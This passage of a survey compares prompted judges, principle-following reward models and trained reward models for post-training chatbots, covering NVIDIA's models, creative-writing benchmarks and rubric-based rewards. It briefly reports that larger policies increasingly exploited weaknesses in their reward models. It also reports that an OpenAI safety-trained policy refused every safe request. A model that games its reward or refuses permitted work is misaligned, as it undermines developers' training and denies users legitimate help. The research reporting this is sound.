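The scalar version, which started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 chatbot, gets its reward from a single yes-or-no reply:

reward = log P(Yes) − log P(No)

In the released model's documentation, NVIDIA (2025) gives the example of the request "What is 1+1?" with the principle "correctness". The answer "1+1=2" scores 4.875, which corresponds to a 99.2 percent probability that the answer is correct, and "1+1=3" scores −4.875, which corresponds to 0.8 percent.

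The score measures how sure the model is that an answer meets the principle, not how fully the answer meets it. Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels because people use rating scales differently and would struggle to separate a concise answer from a very concise one. As a result, an operator who wants the shortest possible answers may get answers that are only short enough to count as concise.

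If q is the probability of Yes, the reward is approximately ln(q / (1 − q)), which changes fastest when q is near 0 or 1. Raising q from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the reward, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. This affects how a policy learns under GRPO, which compares each answer with the average for its group. Suppose five answers to one request have probabilities of 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. Their rewards are about 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.5 and 4.6, with an average of 3.2. The policy therefore moves towards only the best two answers and away from the other three. When nearly all the answers are bad, it moves away from only the worst few and towards the rest.

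Wang and colleagues think this helps a policy concentrate on its best answers when most are good and explore when most are bad. In a simulation with 16 answers per group, answers with q below 0.01 had 3.38 times the average influence on training, compared with 1.88 times when q itself was the reward. However, they didn't train policies with q as the reward to see whether the difference matters in practice.

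### Reading a principle or ignoring it

The Bradley-Terry model was trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers in that dataset, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. The table also includes a generative version of the principle-following model, built on Qwen3-32B, and several generative models for comparison.

| Reward model | Type | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
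|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, with principles (70B) | Scalar | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| NVIDIA, Bradley-Terry | Scalar | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| NVIDIA, with principles (32B) | Generative | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| NVIDIA, trained on preferences (49B) | Generative | 82.7% | 75.1% | 82.1% |
| RM-R1 (32B) | Generative | 83.9% | 66.0% | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything (8B) | Generative | 83.1% | 62.6% | 73.5% |
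| R3 (14B) | Generative | 84.9% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

The scalar model with principles beat the Bradley-Terry model by 5.1 points on RM-Bench and by 7.4 on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Most of the RM-Bench lead came from the hard pairs, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The model with principles scored 80.5 percent on those pairs, and the Bradley-Terry model scored 64.2 percent. On the easy pairs, where the right answer is more elaborate, the model with principles was 3.7 points behind. Naming accuracy as the criterion seems to have made the model less likely to reward length and formatting.

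But the principles also gave the reward model information that the Bradley-Terry model never received. The researchers chose a principle for every category of each benchmark, such as "correctness of answer" for maths. For RM-Bench's safety pairs, they used "safety compliance" when the chatbot should refuse the request and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should answer, which comes close to telling the reward model which answer is correct. An operator seldom has requests sorted like that in advance. For JudgeBench's reasoning problems, the principle was "ethical compliance", which has little to do with logic. The researchers may have tried several principles and kept the one that scored highest. If so, the results overstate what an operator would gain by writing a sensible principle.

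The advantage was also much smaller in smaller models. With 8 billion parameters, the model with principles led the Bradley-Terry model by only 1.1 points on each of the two benchmarks.

### PrincipleBench

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether an answer is correct, so Wang and colleagues built PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. They obtained unreleased annotations from the HelpSteer3-Preference project, in which people had marked whether an answer had any of seven faults, such as repetition, irrelevant material or the wrong language. They reworded each fault as a principle and kept only the verdicts that all three annotators agreed on. They then selected 487 pairs in which one answer met the principle and the other did not. Some of these pairs came from conversations with up to ten earlier turns.

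The Bradley-Terry model scored 89.5 percent even though it takes no principle as input. The model that does take one scored 91.6 percent, a difference of ten pairs out of 487.

A likely reason is that the answer with the fault is usually the worse answer overall. People tend to prefer an answer that doesn't repeat itself to one that does, whether or not anyone mentions repetition. Requiring three annotators to agree probably strengthened this tendency, because it kept the examples with the most glaring faults. PrincipleBench therefore tests whether a reward model can detect bad answers more than whether it follows the principle in its input.

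The scores for individual principles are slightly more informative. On repetition, the model with principles got all 39 pairs right and the Bradley-Terry model got 35. The model with principles was also ahead on clarity, relevance, language and essential information. The Bradley-Terry model did slightly better on meeting the user's requirements and on factual accuracy (91.5 percent against 89.4). The groups are so small that only the overall pattern means much, and even that is weak.

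The same annotations might have supported a harder test, using pairs of answers where the better one depends on which principle the operator names. For example, one answer could be complete but repetitive, while the other is concise but leaves out something essential. These pairs would resemble the reversing pairs that Pitis and colleagues built, but with labels from people.

### One principle at training time or at test time

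Wang and colleagues also trained a version of the scalar model on one fixed principle. This is the closest they came to comparing a reward model retrained for a single objective with a flexible one that takes the objective as input. The table adds this version to the earlier results.

| Scalar model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on preferences | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Trained only on "helpfulness", yes or no | 79.9% | 71.4% |
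| Trained on all principles, always told "accuracy of information" | 81.9% | 70.9% |
| Trained on all principles, told a suitable one for each category | 83.6% | 76.3% |

The flexible model in the third row scored 2.0 points higher than the dedicated one on RM-Bench and 0.5 lower on JudgeBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that training on many principles can be worthwhile even for someone who will use only one.

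The comparison is confounded because the two models used different principles. The dedicated model learned "helpfulness" from answers labeled yes if all three annotators had called them mostly or perfectly helpful, and no if all three had called them slightly helpful or not helpful. The flexible model was given the principle "accuracy of information". Both benchmarks mainly reward correctness, so this principle suited them better than the dedicated model's broad judgment, which probably also counts thoroughness and presentation. Both models scored 85.3 percent on RM-Bench's easy pairs. On the hard pairs, where presentation is misleading, the dedicated model scored 72.2 percent and the flexible one 79.6 percent. The choice of principle alone could produce that pattern and the whole 2-point lead.

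On JudgeBench, the flexible model trailed by about two pairs out of 350, effectively a tie, even with the better-suited principle. The amount of training doesn't explain either result, because the best checkpoint of each model had seen about 32,000 examples. So the ablation provides little evidence about whether prompting matches retraining, and any bias in it favours prompting.

The researchers could have made a proper comparison by training a dedicated model on the labels for accuracy, one of the most common qualities in their data, and testing it against the flexible model under the same principle. This would have taken little compute, since the dedicated "helpfulness" model had taken only 30 node-hours.

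The ablation is better evidence for the value of choosing a principle to suit the request. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every request, the flexible model's lead over the Bradley-Terry model on JudgeBench fell from 7.4 points to 2.0. On RM-Bench's safety pairs, the same change lowered its score from 96.9 to 92.2 percent, close to the Bradley-Terry model's 91.4. The weights were identical in both runs, so the prompt's wording caused these differences. An operator could get much of that benefit, but would need to know which principle suits each request.

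### Why the reasoning models did worse on PrincipleBench

The generative model with principles was the most accurate model compared on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it scored 83.8 percent on PrincipleBench, below every scalar model tested, including two older Bradley-Terry models from NVIDIA. The other generative models scored even lower. The PrincipleBench results are some evidence against the common view, repeated in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, that generative reward models generalise better than Bradley-Terry ones.

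Wang and colleagues suggest that generative reward models usually start from reasoning models, whose training on maths and code rewards only correctness. The reward models would then focus on whether an answer is right and neglect repetition or clarity. The scores for individual principles only partly fit this explanation. The generative model scored well below the scalar model on relevance (79.7 percent against 94.9), but it also scored lower on factual accuracy (84.0 against 89.4), where a focus on correctness should have helped.

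Another possible cause is that the two models were built on different bases, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, so reasoning may not be the cause at all. Writing out an argument may also commit the reasoning model to a firm verdict. If it concludes "yes" for both answers, the ranking depends on a tiny difference between two probabilities near 1. The scalar model replies immediately and may retain more of its uncertainty.

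Position bias explains some of the errors made by the other generative models. RewardAnything got 77.1 percent of JudgeBench pairs right when the correct answer came first and 65.1 percent when it came second. It got 62.6 percent right in both orders, which is the score that counts on this benchmark. For about one pair in seven, it found the correct answer only when that answer came first. NVIDIA's two principle-following models score each answer separately, so position bias can't explain the generative one's low score on PrincipleBench.

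The scalar model was therefore both more accurate and more than 100 times faster for rewarding style or completeness. When NVIDIA trained a policy, each batch had 512 answers to score, four for each of 128 requests. Scoring them one after another would take under a minute at roughly 0.1 seconds each, but almost an hour and a half at 10 seconds each. Running many copies of the model in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computing cost.

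### Policies trained with and without principles

Wang and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-32B with GRPO. The generative model with principles supplied the reward for one copy, and the Bradley-Terry model supplied it for the other. The main test was Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, mostly on maths and coding. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each copy's answers with those of OpenAI's o3-mini.

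| Policy | Arena Hard v2 | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 44.0 | 9.38 | 67.57 |
| Trained with Bradley-Terry | 47.5 | 9.45 | 67.38 |
| Trained with principles | 55.6 | 9.50 | 70.33 |

The 8.1-point difference on Arena Hard is far larger than the margins of error, which are under 2 points. None of the judge models in these tests was used in training, so the policy wasn't simply trained to satisfy the models that scored it. The researchers turned off Arena Hard's adjustment for length and formatting because they found that the adjusted results weren't reproducible, which may have favored longer or more heavily formatted answers.

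It is less clear that the principles caused the improvement. The more successful reward model also reasoned before giving a score, which the Bradley-Terry model didn't do, and was built on the same Qwen model as the policy. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a base model with the policy is a large advantage. NVIDIA's 49-billion-parameter generative model, trained on preferences for the same requests, would have been a closer baseline.

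The researchers also used the scalar model with principles to train the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 chatbot. Its Arena Hard score rose from 5.7 to 11.9, its MT-Bench score from 8.29 to 9.17 and its WildBench score from 52.5 to 59.2. These gains show that fast scalar rewards can train a policy, in this case one with the same base model as the reward model. But the researchers didn't train the same chatbot with a Bradley-Terry model for comparison, so how much the principles contributed is unknown.

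Neither run gave the reward model a new objective. Each training request came with a principle taken from the comments on its original answers, so the reward model might score answers to one request for clarity and answers to the next for accuracy. The tests measured general quality. The experiments support using principles to organise human feedback, but Yu and colleagues' safety experiment is still the closest test of what happens when an operator replaces one objective with another.

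### New principles between rounds of training

NVIDIA has since used the method in its chatbots. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, it trained a generative reward model to follow principles in the same way and used the principles to guide how the chatbot handles safety and questions about its identity.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a case closer to the broadband company's problem. NVIDIA used several rounds to train one of the models that taught Ultra to chat. After each round, the team tested the policy for weaknesses and collected requests that targeted them. The reward model follows the principles it is given, so the team could change what it rewarded "without retraining the reward model itself". Given several principles, the reward model scores and ranks two answers under each one and then makes an overall judgment, but only the overall scores are used to train the policy.

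NVIDIA reports no comparison with a reward model retrained between rounds, so this is evidence that developers find the approach convenient, but it doesn't show that the approach works as well as retraining. The company also found that larger policies were increasingly able to exploit weaknesses in their reward models, especially the smaller ones. Reasoning reward models reduced the problem, but substantial failures remained. New principles could redirect a reward model from one round to the next, but to address these failures NVIDIA still had to train a stronger one on more data, with Ultra itself as the base.

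## Creative writing: prompted judges against reward models trained for the task (2025 and 2026)

Retraining should be most likely to beat prompting in creative writing, because what makes a short story worth reading is much harder to describe in a prompt than a criterion like "accuracy of information". Readers still show what they value through their votes and ratings, and a reward model can learn from those. Creative writing also has dedicated reward models trained on labels for the same objective that the prompted judges are given, which NVIDIA's experiments lacked.

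### LitBench: votes on Reddit stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea and others write stories about it. The dataset pairs stories about the same idea and counts the one with more upvotes as better.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. Both stories needed at least 10 upvotes, and the totals had to differ by at least 25 percent. The winner also had to be the later story, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story won in 65 percent of the remaining pairs. To stop a reward model from succeeding on length alone, they sorted the pairs into 100 groups by length difference and removed pairs until winners were longer as often as they were shorter. That left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

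This filtering helped more than extra data did. Two less strictly filtered training sets had 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, but accuracy reached only 65 percent without the timing rule and 70 percent without the length control.

Fein and colleagues made a reasonable effort to find good prompts for the judges. They wrote six, some listing qualities such as imagery and tension, others telling the judge to predict which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each model family, they kept the prompt that worked best on 500 training pairs. They also tried software that optimises prompts automatically, but it produced worse ones.

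| Judge | Agreement with Reddit voters |
|---|---|
| Trained Bradley-Terry model (Llama, 8B) | 78% |
| Trained generative model, no reasoning (Qwen, 7B) | 78% |
| Trained generative model, with reasoning | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), prompted | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B), prompted | 58.1% |

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored about 20 points higher when trained than when prompted. Prompting Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead would have achieved three-quarters of that improvement without any training. Fein and colleagues therefore call the leading commercial models a viable substitute when no preference data are available. Training is cheap when the data exist, since the labels were free and the largest reward models took up to a day to train on one machine with eight graphics processors.

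The five-point lead over Claude could partly reflect the habits of one Reddit forum, because the training and test stories both come from it. To check, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 ideas, then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the stories that the Bradley-Terry model ranked best and worst. The 2026 version of *LitBench* reports that people preferred the top-ranked story 56.4 percent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than chance. The reward model had therefore learned something that applies outside Reddit, but not much, given that the comparison was between its highest and lowest ranked of 64 stories.

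### WritingPreferenceBench: expert ratings with the errors removed

A reward model can do well on many benchmarks by spotting mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which was built to rule this out. Twenty language models wrote responses to requests in eight genres, from poetry to product manuals, and an automatic screen removed those with factual errors, bad grammar or obvious departures from the request. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too different. The benchmark has 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

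The length control looks imperfect. The winning English texts varied three times as much in length as the losing ones, which couldn't happen if every pair were closely matched.

| Model | Type | English | Chinese | Range across English genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 (Qwen 2.5, 7B) | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% | 65.5–92.0% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 14B) | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% | 52.2–71.3% |
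| RM-R1 (DeepSeek-Qwen, 7B) | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% | 37.9–64.8% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% | 44.8–78.3% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% | 41.4–65.2% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | Prompted | 68.7% | 62.5% | 56.5–74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7% | 62.7% | 34.8–80.0% |
| Claude 4 Opus | Prompted | 61.0% | 56.0% | 43.5–65.7% |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted | 48.1% | 42.0% | 21.7–72.0% |

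Ying and colleagues report averages of 52.7 percent for four scalar reward models and 53.9 percent for 14 prompted judges. They contrast these with 81.8 percent for generative reward models, but that is one model's score in one language. The three generative models average 64.6 percent across both languages. The scalar average is also unreliable, because two quite different scalar models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error.

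The researchers' own results give little support to their conclusion that judging style may require written reasoning. The other two RM-R1 models also reason, and they scored between 50 and 63 percent. Prompted judges with extended reasoning did no better than those without it, and in LitBench reasoning lowered accuracy by six points.

Some of the variation between genres is probably noise. One scalar model scored 18.2 percent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 percent on Chinese role-playing, but the percentages reported for those genres suggest there were only about 11 and 13 pairs, so the model apparently got two right in poetry and eight in role-playing. The differences in larger genres are harder to dismiss as noise. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 57.4 percent of English functional documents and 40.8 percent of English fiction, which suggests that it consistently chose fiction that the annotators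 did not. The order was reversed in Chinese, at 46.7 percent on functional documents and 61.6 percent on fiction. Only four annotators rated the English texts and seven others the Chinese ones, so individual tastes may explain part of these differences.

In WritingPreferenceBench, the prompted judges got much less guidance than the annotators. The judges' instructions named creativity, style and emotional resonance. The annotators had detailed guidelines for each genre and still spent eight hours in training, where they rated 50 practice texts and discussed their disagreements. The benchmark doesn't compare prompting with retraining, because nobody trained a reward model on these annotators' ratings.

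### Taste that nobody has written down

A prompt can convey only what its author can put into words, but preference data records what people chose even when they could not explain why. A reward model trained on that data may therefore learn a standard that nobody has ever stated, which philosophers call tacit knowledge.

In one LitBench pair, both stories responded to a request for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer finishes to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. In the losing one, Satan finally defeats God and smears blood over the walls of an asylum. Both have a twist, so a prompt that rewards twists wouldn't separate them. The prompt's author could add a rule that the twist should make sense of what came before, but would need another rule for the next pair.

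The obvious reply is that a language model can study the choices, infer the criteria and write them into the prompt, much as Pitis and colleagues inferred user profiles. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested how far this can go, using stories from the same Reddit forum among 42 prediction tasks:

1. Four existing methods propose criteria that might explain the upvotes. One shows a language model examples of popular and unpopular stories and asks what distinguishes them.
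2. A language model scores every story on each criterion, using a prompt that the researchers have optimised for it. One criterion is whether the story can be read aloud without stumbling.
3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns to predict popularity from those scores alone.
4. Another copy learns from the full text as well.

The measure is AUC, the chance that a popular story gets a higher score than an unpopular one (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.607 with eight criteria and 0.665 with 144. The researchers estimate that adding more criteria would never raise it above 0.668. The model that read the text reached 0.79, so the 144 criteria achieved 57 percent of its improvement over guessing.

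This is strong evidence that inferred criteria miss something, especially since the method used the upvotes to learn how much each criterion should count, which an operator writing a prompt would have to guess. But not all of what they miss is taste. When the researchers corrected for cues that predict upvotes without improving a story, such as signs of when it was posted, the text model's AUC fell towards 0.73. That loss is about as large as the trained models' lead over Claude in LitBench, so similar cues may account for some of that lead. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that judging the criteria perfectly would add at most 0.031, roughly half of the remaining gap.

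Two people, asked what the stories and articles that the criteria undervalued had in common, named qualities including clarity, surprise and novelty, which are hard to specify. Novelty also depends on what else readers have seen. A model trained on thousands of stories from the forum can learn which ideas are stale there, while a judge with a list of criteria is given one story at a time.

The two models also ranked stories written by language models differently. For a request about a necromancer, the criteria model gave a higher score to a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, while the text model scored a first-person account with no dialogue higher. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model gave more weight to escalation and payoff, and the text model gave more to rhythm, subtext and voice. Nobody has trained a policy on either score, but one trained on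 the criteria model's score would presumably produce more stories like the master and apprentice scene.

However, some preferences are harder to put into words than others. Criteria did as well as the text model on "best of" lists chosen by editors, but captured about 85 percent of its advantage on Reddit jokes. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, so a crowd's standard may be the hardest to state, because no single member holds all of it. *SlopBench* (2026) cites an analysis of 115 people who voted on chatbot answers. Preferences fitted to each voter separately had an average correlation of 0.04 with the overall ranking, although a different method of scoring the votes gave 0.43. An operator with particular tastes may therefore gain little from a reward model trained on everyone's votes.

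Operators can also put the examples themselves in the prompt instead of criteria. *LitReview Arena* (2026) describes a judge of literature reviews that retrieves relevant examples of expert judgments. Across five measures, adding the examples raised the correlations between GPT-5.4's rankings of competing systems and the experts' rankings from 0.37–0.77 to 0.83–0.95. In a test with a Qwen model, randomly chosen examples helped less than retrieved ones. The method still needs a test on data like LitBench's, because literature reviews have more explicit standards than fiction, and ranking whole systems is easier than ranking two stories.

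### Whether newer models have closed the gap

In 2026, small models still judged stories much less accurately when prompted than when trained for the task. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four, where guessing gives 25 percent. Qwen3-8B scored 53.5 percent when prompted and 75.0 percent after training on about 100,000 pairs. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3 percent. The trained model's score probably overstates how well it judges stories. Language models labelled roughly half of its training pairs and proposed most of the test labels, which people then checked, so it may partly have learned to agree with other language models.

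General-purpose training did not match dedicated training either. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained general-purpose generative reward models on 60,000 pairs from seven sources, including LitBench. A separate component learned from 12,000 written critiques which points a human critic would raise, and the models earned extra reward for reasoning that covered those points. On LitBench's test, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose from 67.0 to 69.6 percent with the extra reward, but only to 67.2 percent without it. Fein and colleagues' dedicated models scored 78 percent, though Li and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and stories were a fraction of their data.

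It is unclear whether prompting the strongest models of late 2026 would match a dedicated reward model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the best prompted judges in these comparisons, are now old, and a better model could close the five-point gap. Stating the preference doesn't solve the problem, since even when the request implied the desired style, the most accurate reward model that Zhou and Li tested ranked only 67.7 percent of writing pairs correctly.

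Other work gives reasons for caution about prompted judges. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human readers' ratings of stories by people and by language models differed significantly on only two of 11 qualities. A prompted judge strongly favoured the AI-written stories, and its scores differed from the readers' on all 11. On some qualities it gave every AI-written story the same score, which would give a policy no training signal. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reproduces an extreme case in which all five judges preferred a story by GPT-5 on every measure, while human readers preferred GPT-4o's story on four of the six.

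The wording of the question can also matter a great deal. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which of two stories was better. When asked which was more creative, the base models still passed, but every judge with further training failed.

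## Rubrics written for each task and scored by a general model (2024 to 2026)

The prompted judges in LitBench used the same instructions for every pair of stories. Other teams write a separate checklist, or rubric, for each request or kind of request. A general language model with no reward training scores the policy's answers against the rubric, and the scores become the reward. Of current methods, this comes closest to replacing retraining with a prompt, because a new objective needs only a new rubric.

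### From a medical question to a policy update

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. A language model reads the question and a reference answer, then writes a seven-item rubric. It labels each item essential, important, optional or pitfall, and the researchers convert those labels into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

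Suppose the policy writes two answers. Answer A applies the standard formula to the patient's results and explains why doctors start with a partial correction, but doesn't give a dose. Answer B recommends 150 milliequivalents (mEq) and explains why more would be risky, but doesn't show a calculation.

| Rubric item, paraphrased | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | Yes | No |
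| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

A judge, here GPT-4o-mini, decides whether the answer meets each item. With c = 1 for an item that is met and c = 0 for one that isn't, the reward is:

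reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Answer A gets 3.6 / 5.3, or 0.68, and answer B gets 2.6 / 5.3, or 0.49. The policy writes 16 answers to each question. If their average reward is 0.6, the GRPO update makes answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely, even though only B includes a bicarbonate dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10. This version did better overall than the weighted sum.

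### OpenAI's rules for refusals

OpenAI had already used written rules as a reward in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, wrote theirs for three kinds of request: those a chatbot should refuse, those it should refuse gently and those it should answer. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers write yes-or-no propositions, such as whether an answer contains a short apology or criticises the user. They also specify which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each kind of request.
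2. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of an answer. The researchers tuned its prompts by hand on 518 answers that they had labelled themselves.
3. A linear model combines about 20 of these probabilities into a safety score.
4. The safety score is added to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The weights in step 3 come from synthetic answers whose correct ranking is known. Fitting them minimises this loss, where R is the total reward:

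loss = max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer))

The loss is 0.6 if the better answer leads by 0.4, and zero if it leads by 1 or more. About 300 requests per category were enough. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

The main baseline used a reward model trained on the helpfulness data and on human safety comparisons. Annotators who knew OpenAI's safety policy made these comparisons by rating answers to the same safety requests. The table gives the human evaluation results. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

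| Source of the safety reward | No disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Reward model trained on human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rules gave a better balance, but not the safest policy. This comparison is fairer than most because both methods aimed at the same written policy. However, the human-labeled data at first contained too few low-ranked refusals of safe requests, so the first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the evaluation. The team repaired the data, but some of the remaining overcaution may come from that shortage rather than from any limit of retraining. The evaluators were members of the research team, although they didn't know which policy had written each answer.

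Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The resulting policy was safer and refused 10 percent fewer safe requests, so a developer could update an old reward model's objective without retraining it. But the grader has to be capable. The largest one judged 93.6 percent of the propositions correctly, compared with 74.8 percent for one trained with about 0.5 percent as much compute.

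### A rubric for every request

A rubric written for a single task can include details that rules for broad kinds of request can't, such as a particular patient's dose. Gunjal and colleagues generated about 20,000 rubrics each for medical and science questions and used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, models trained with rubric rewards scored up to 31 percent higher, in relative terms, than models trained with rewards from a judge without a rubric. None of the baselines used a trained reward model.

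A smaller experiment on HealthBench shows where the gain came from:

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer provided about two-thirds of the improvement, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2 points. In a separate test, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each question. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and marked the final answers, which makes all of these figures less certain.

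Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared their method with trained reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. Four Qwen models of different sizes answered each request, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways such answers could fail. The same large model then scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each item in the list, averaging 25 attempts. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the researchers averaged its result into the score.

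The researchers used these scores to choose the better answer in each pair, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model during training. For the baselines, they used other scorers to choose the better answers.

| What chose the better answer | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
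| No training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork (27B, trained) | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM (8B, trained) | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen (72B), no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen (72B), with checklists and programs | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The paper's title is too strong. Checklists gave the best results on InFoBench and FollowBench, which test how well models follow detailed instructions, but Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length removed about half of its AlpacaEval lead. Both trained reward models had learned general preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reward model retrained on detailed instructions would have done.

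It is better evidence that checklists help a prompted judge, because the same 72-billion-parameter model, with a nearly identical prompt, did worse on all four benchmarks without them. However, grading with the checklists took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Using only five attempts per item cut this to 40 hours but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

In 2026, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* combined rubrics with an overall judgment. GPT-5 writes the rubric before training, from the request alone, and a Qwen model writes programs to check explicit constraints such as word limits. During training, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model marks each rubric item yes, partly or no, which gives a rubric score s_r. In a separate call without the rubric, it gives the answer an overall score s_g. If s_c is the share of programs that the answer passes, the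 reward is:

reward = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1, and α falls during training so that the overall score counts for less. If s_r = 0.8, s_c = 0.5, s_g = 0.9 and α = 1, the reward is 0.73.

In a controlled run, the researchers changed the reward and kept the policy, the requests and the training budget fixed. The policy's average over three benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 49.9 with the full reward, and to 44.2 with a trained 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Most of the difference came from IFEval, which tests constraints that programs can check. On WritingBench the scores were nearly tied at 59.3 and 58.7, and the rubric alone scored 57.9. Skywork was again an off-the-shelf general-purpose model, and it was much smaller than the Qwen judge.

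On RewardBench 2, rubric scores alone were right 77.0 percent of the time, overall scores alone 80.0 percent, and the two combined 84.7 percent. Scoring the answer as a whole evidently captures things that a list of criteria misses.

### Who writes the criteria

In all of these methods, the criteria are text that an operator can read and change, even if a language model wrote the first draft. Changing the rubric writer had little effect in two comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues got similar results from human-written and machine-written rubrics, and replacing GPT-5 with an open Qwen model as the writer lowered the 2026 method's RewardBench 2 score by only 0.6 points.

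DeepSeek-GRM and RM-R1 are trained reward models that write their own criteria. DeepSeek-GRM, trained with a method called Self-Principled Critique Tuning, generates principles for each request and critiques the answers against them. Before judging answers, RM-R1 writes a rubric if the request is chat and solves the problem itself if it is a reasoning task. Users can't replace these criteria with their own. These models suit a developer who wants a general-purpose judge and has no time to write rubrics, but they don't help an operator whose objective differs from the one in the training labels.

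Users can have some influence over the criteria a reward model writes. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a weighted rubric for each request, based on the user's past choices and any stated preferences. Training rewards it for ranking the user's preferred answer first and separately for covering the user's stated preferences. It can also average scores from several rubrics, including some inferred from similar users, which raised accuracy by about 3 percent. A user who disagrees with the result can state a preference more clearly, but the model still sets the weight that preference gets.

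### When one criterion affects another

A rubric is useful partly because it scores qualities separately, but judges don't always keep them apart. A teacher who likes an essay's style may mark its argument too generously, a bias psychologists call the halo effect. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "criteria entanglement" for the same tendency in language models.

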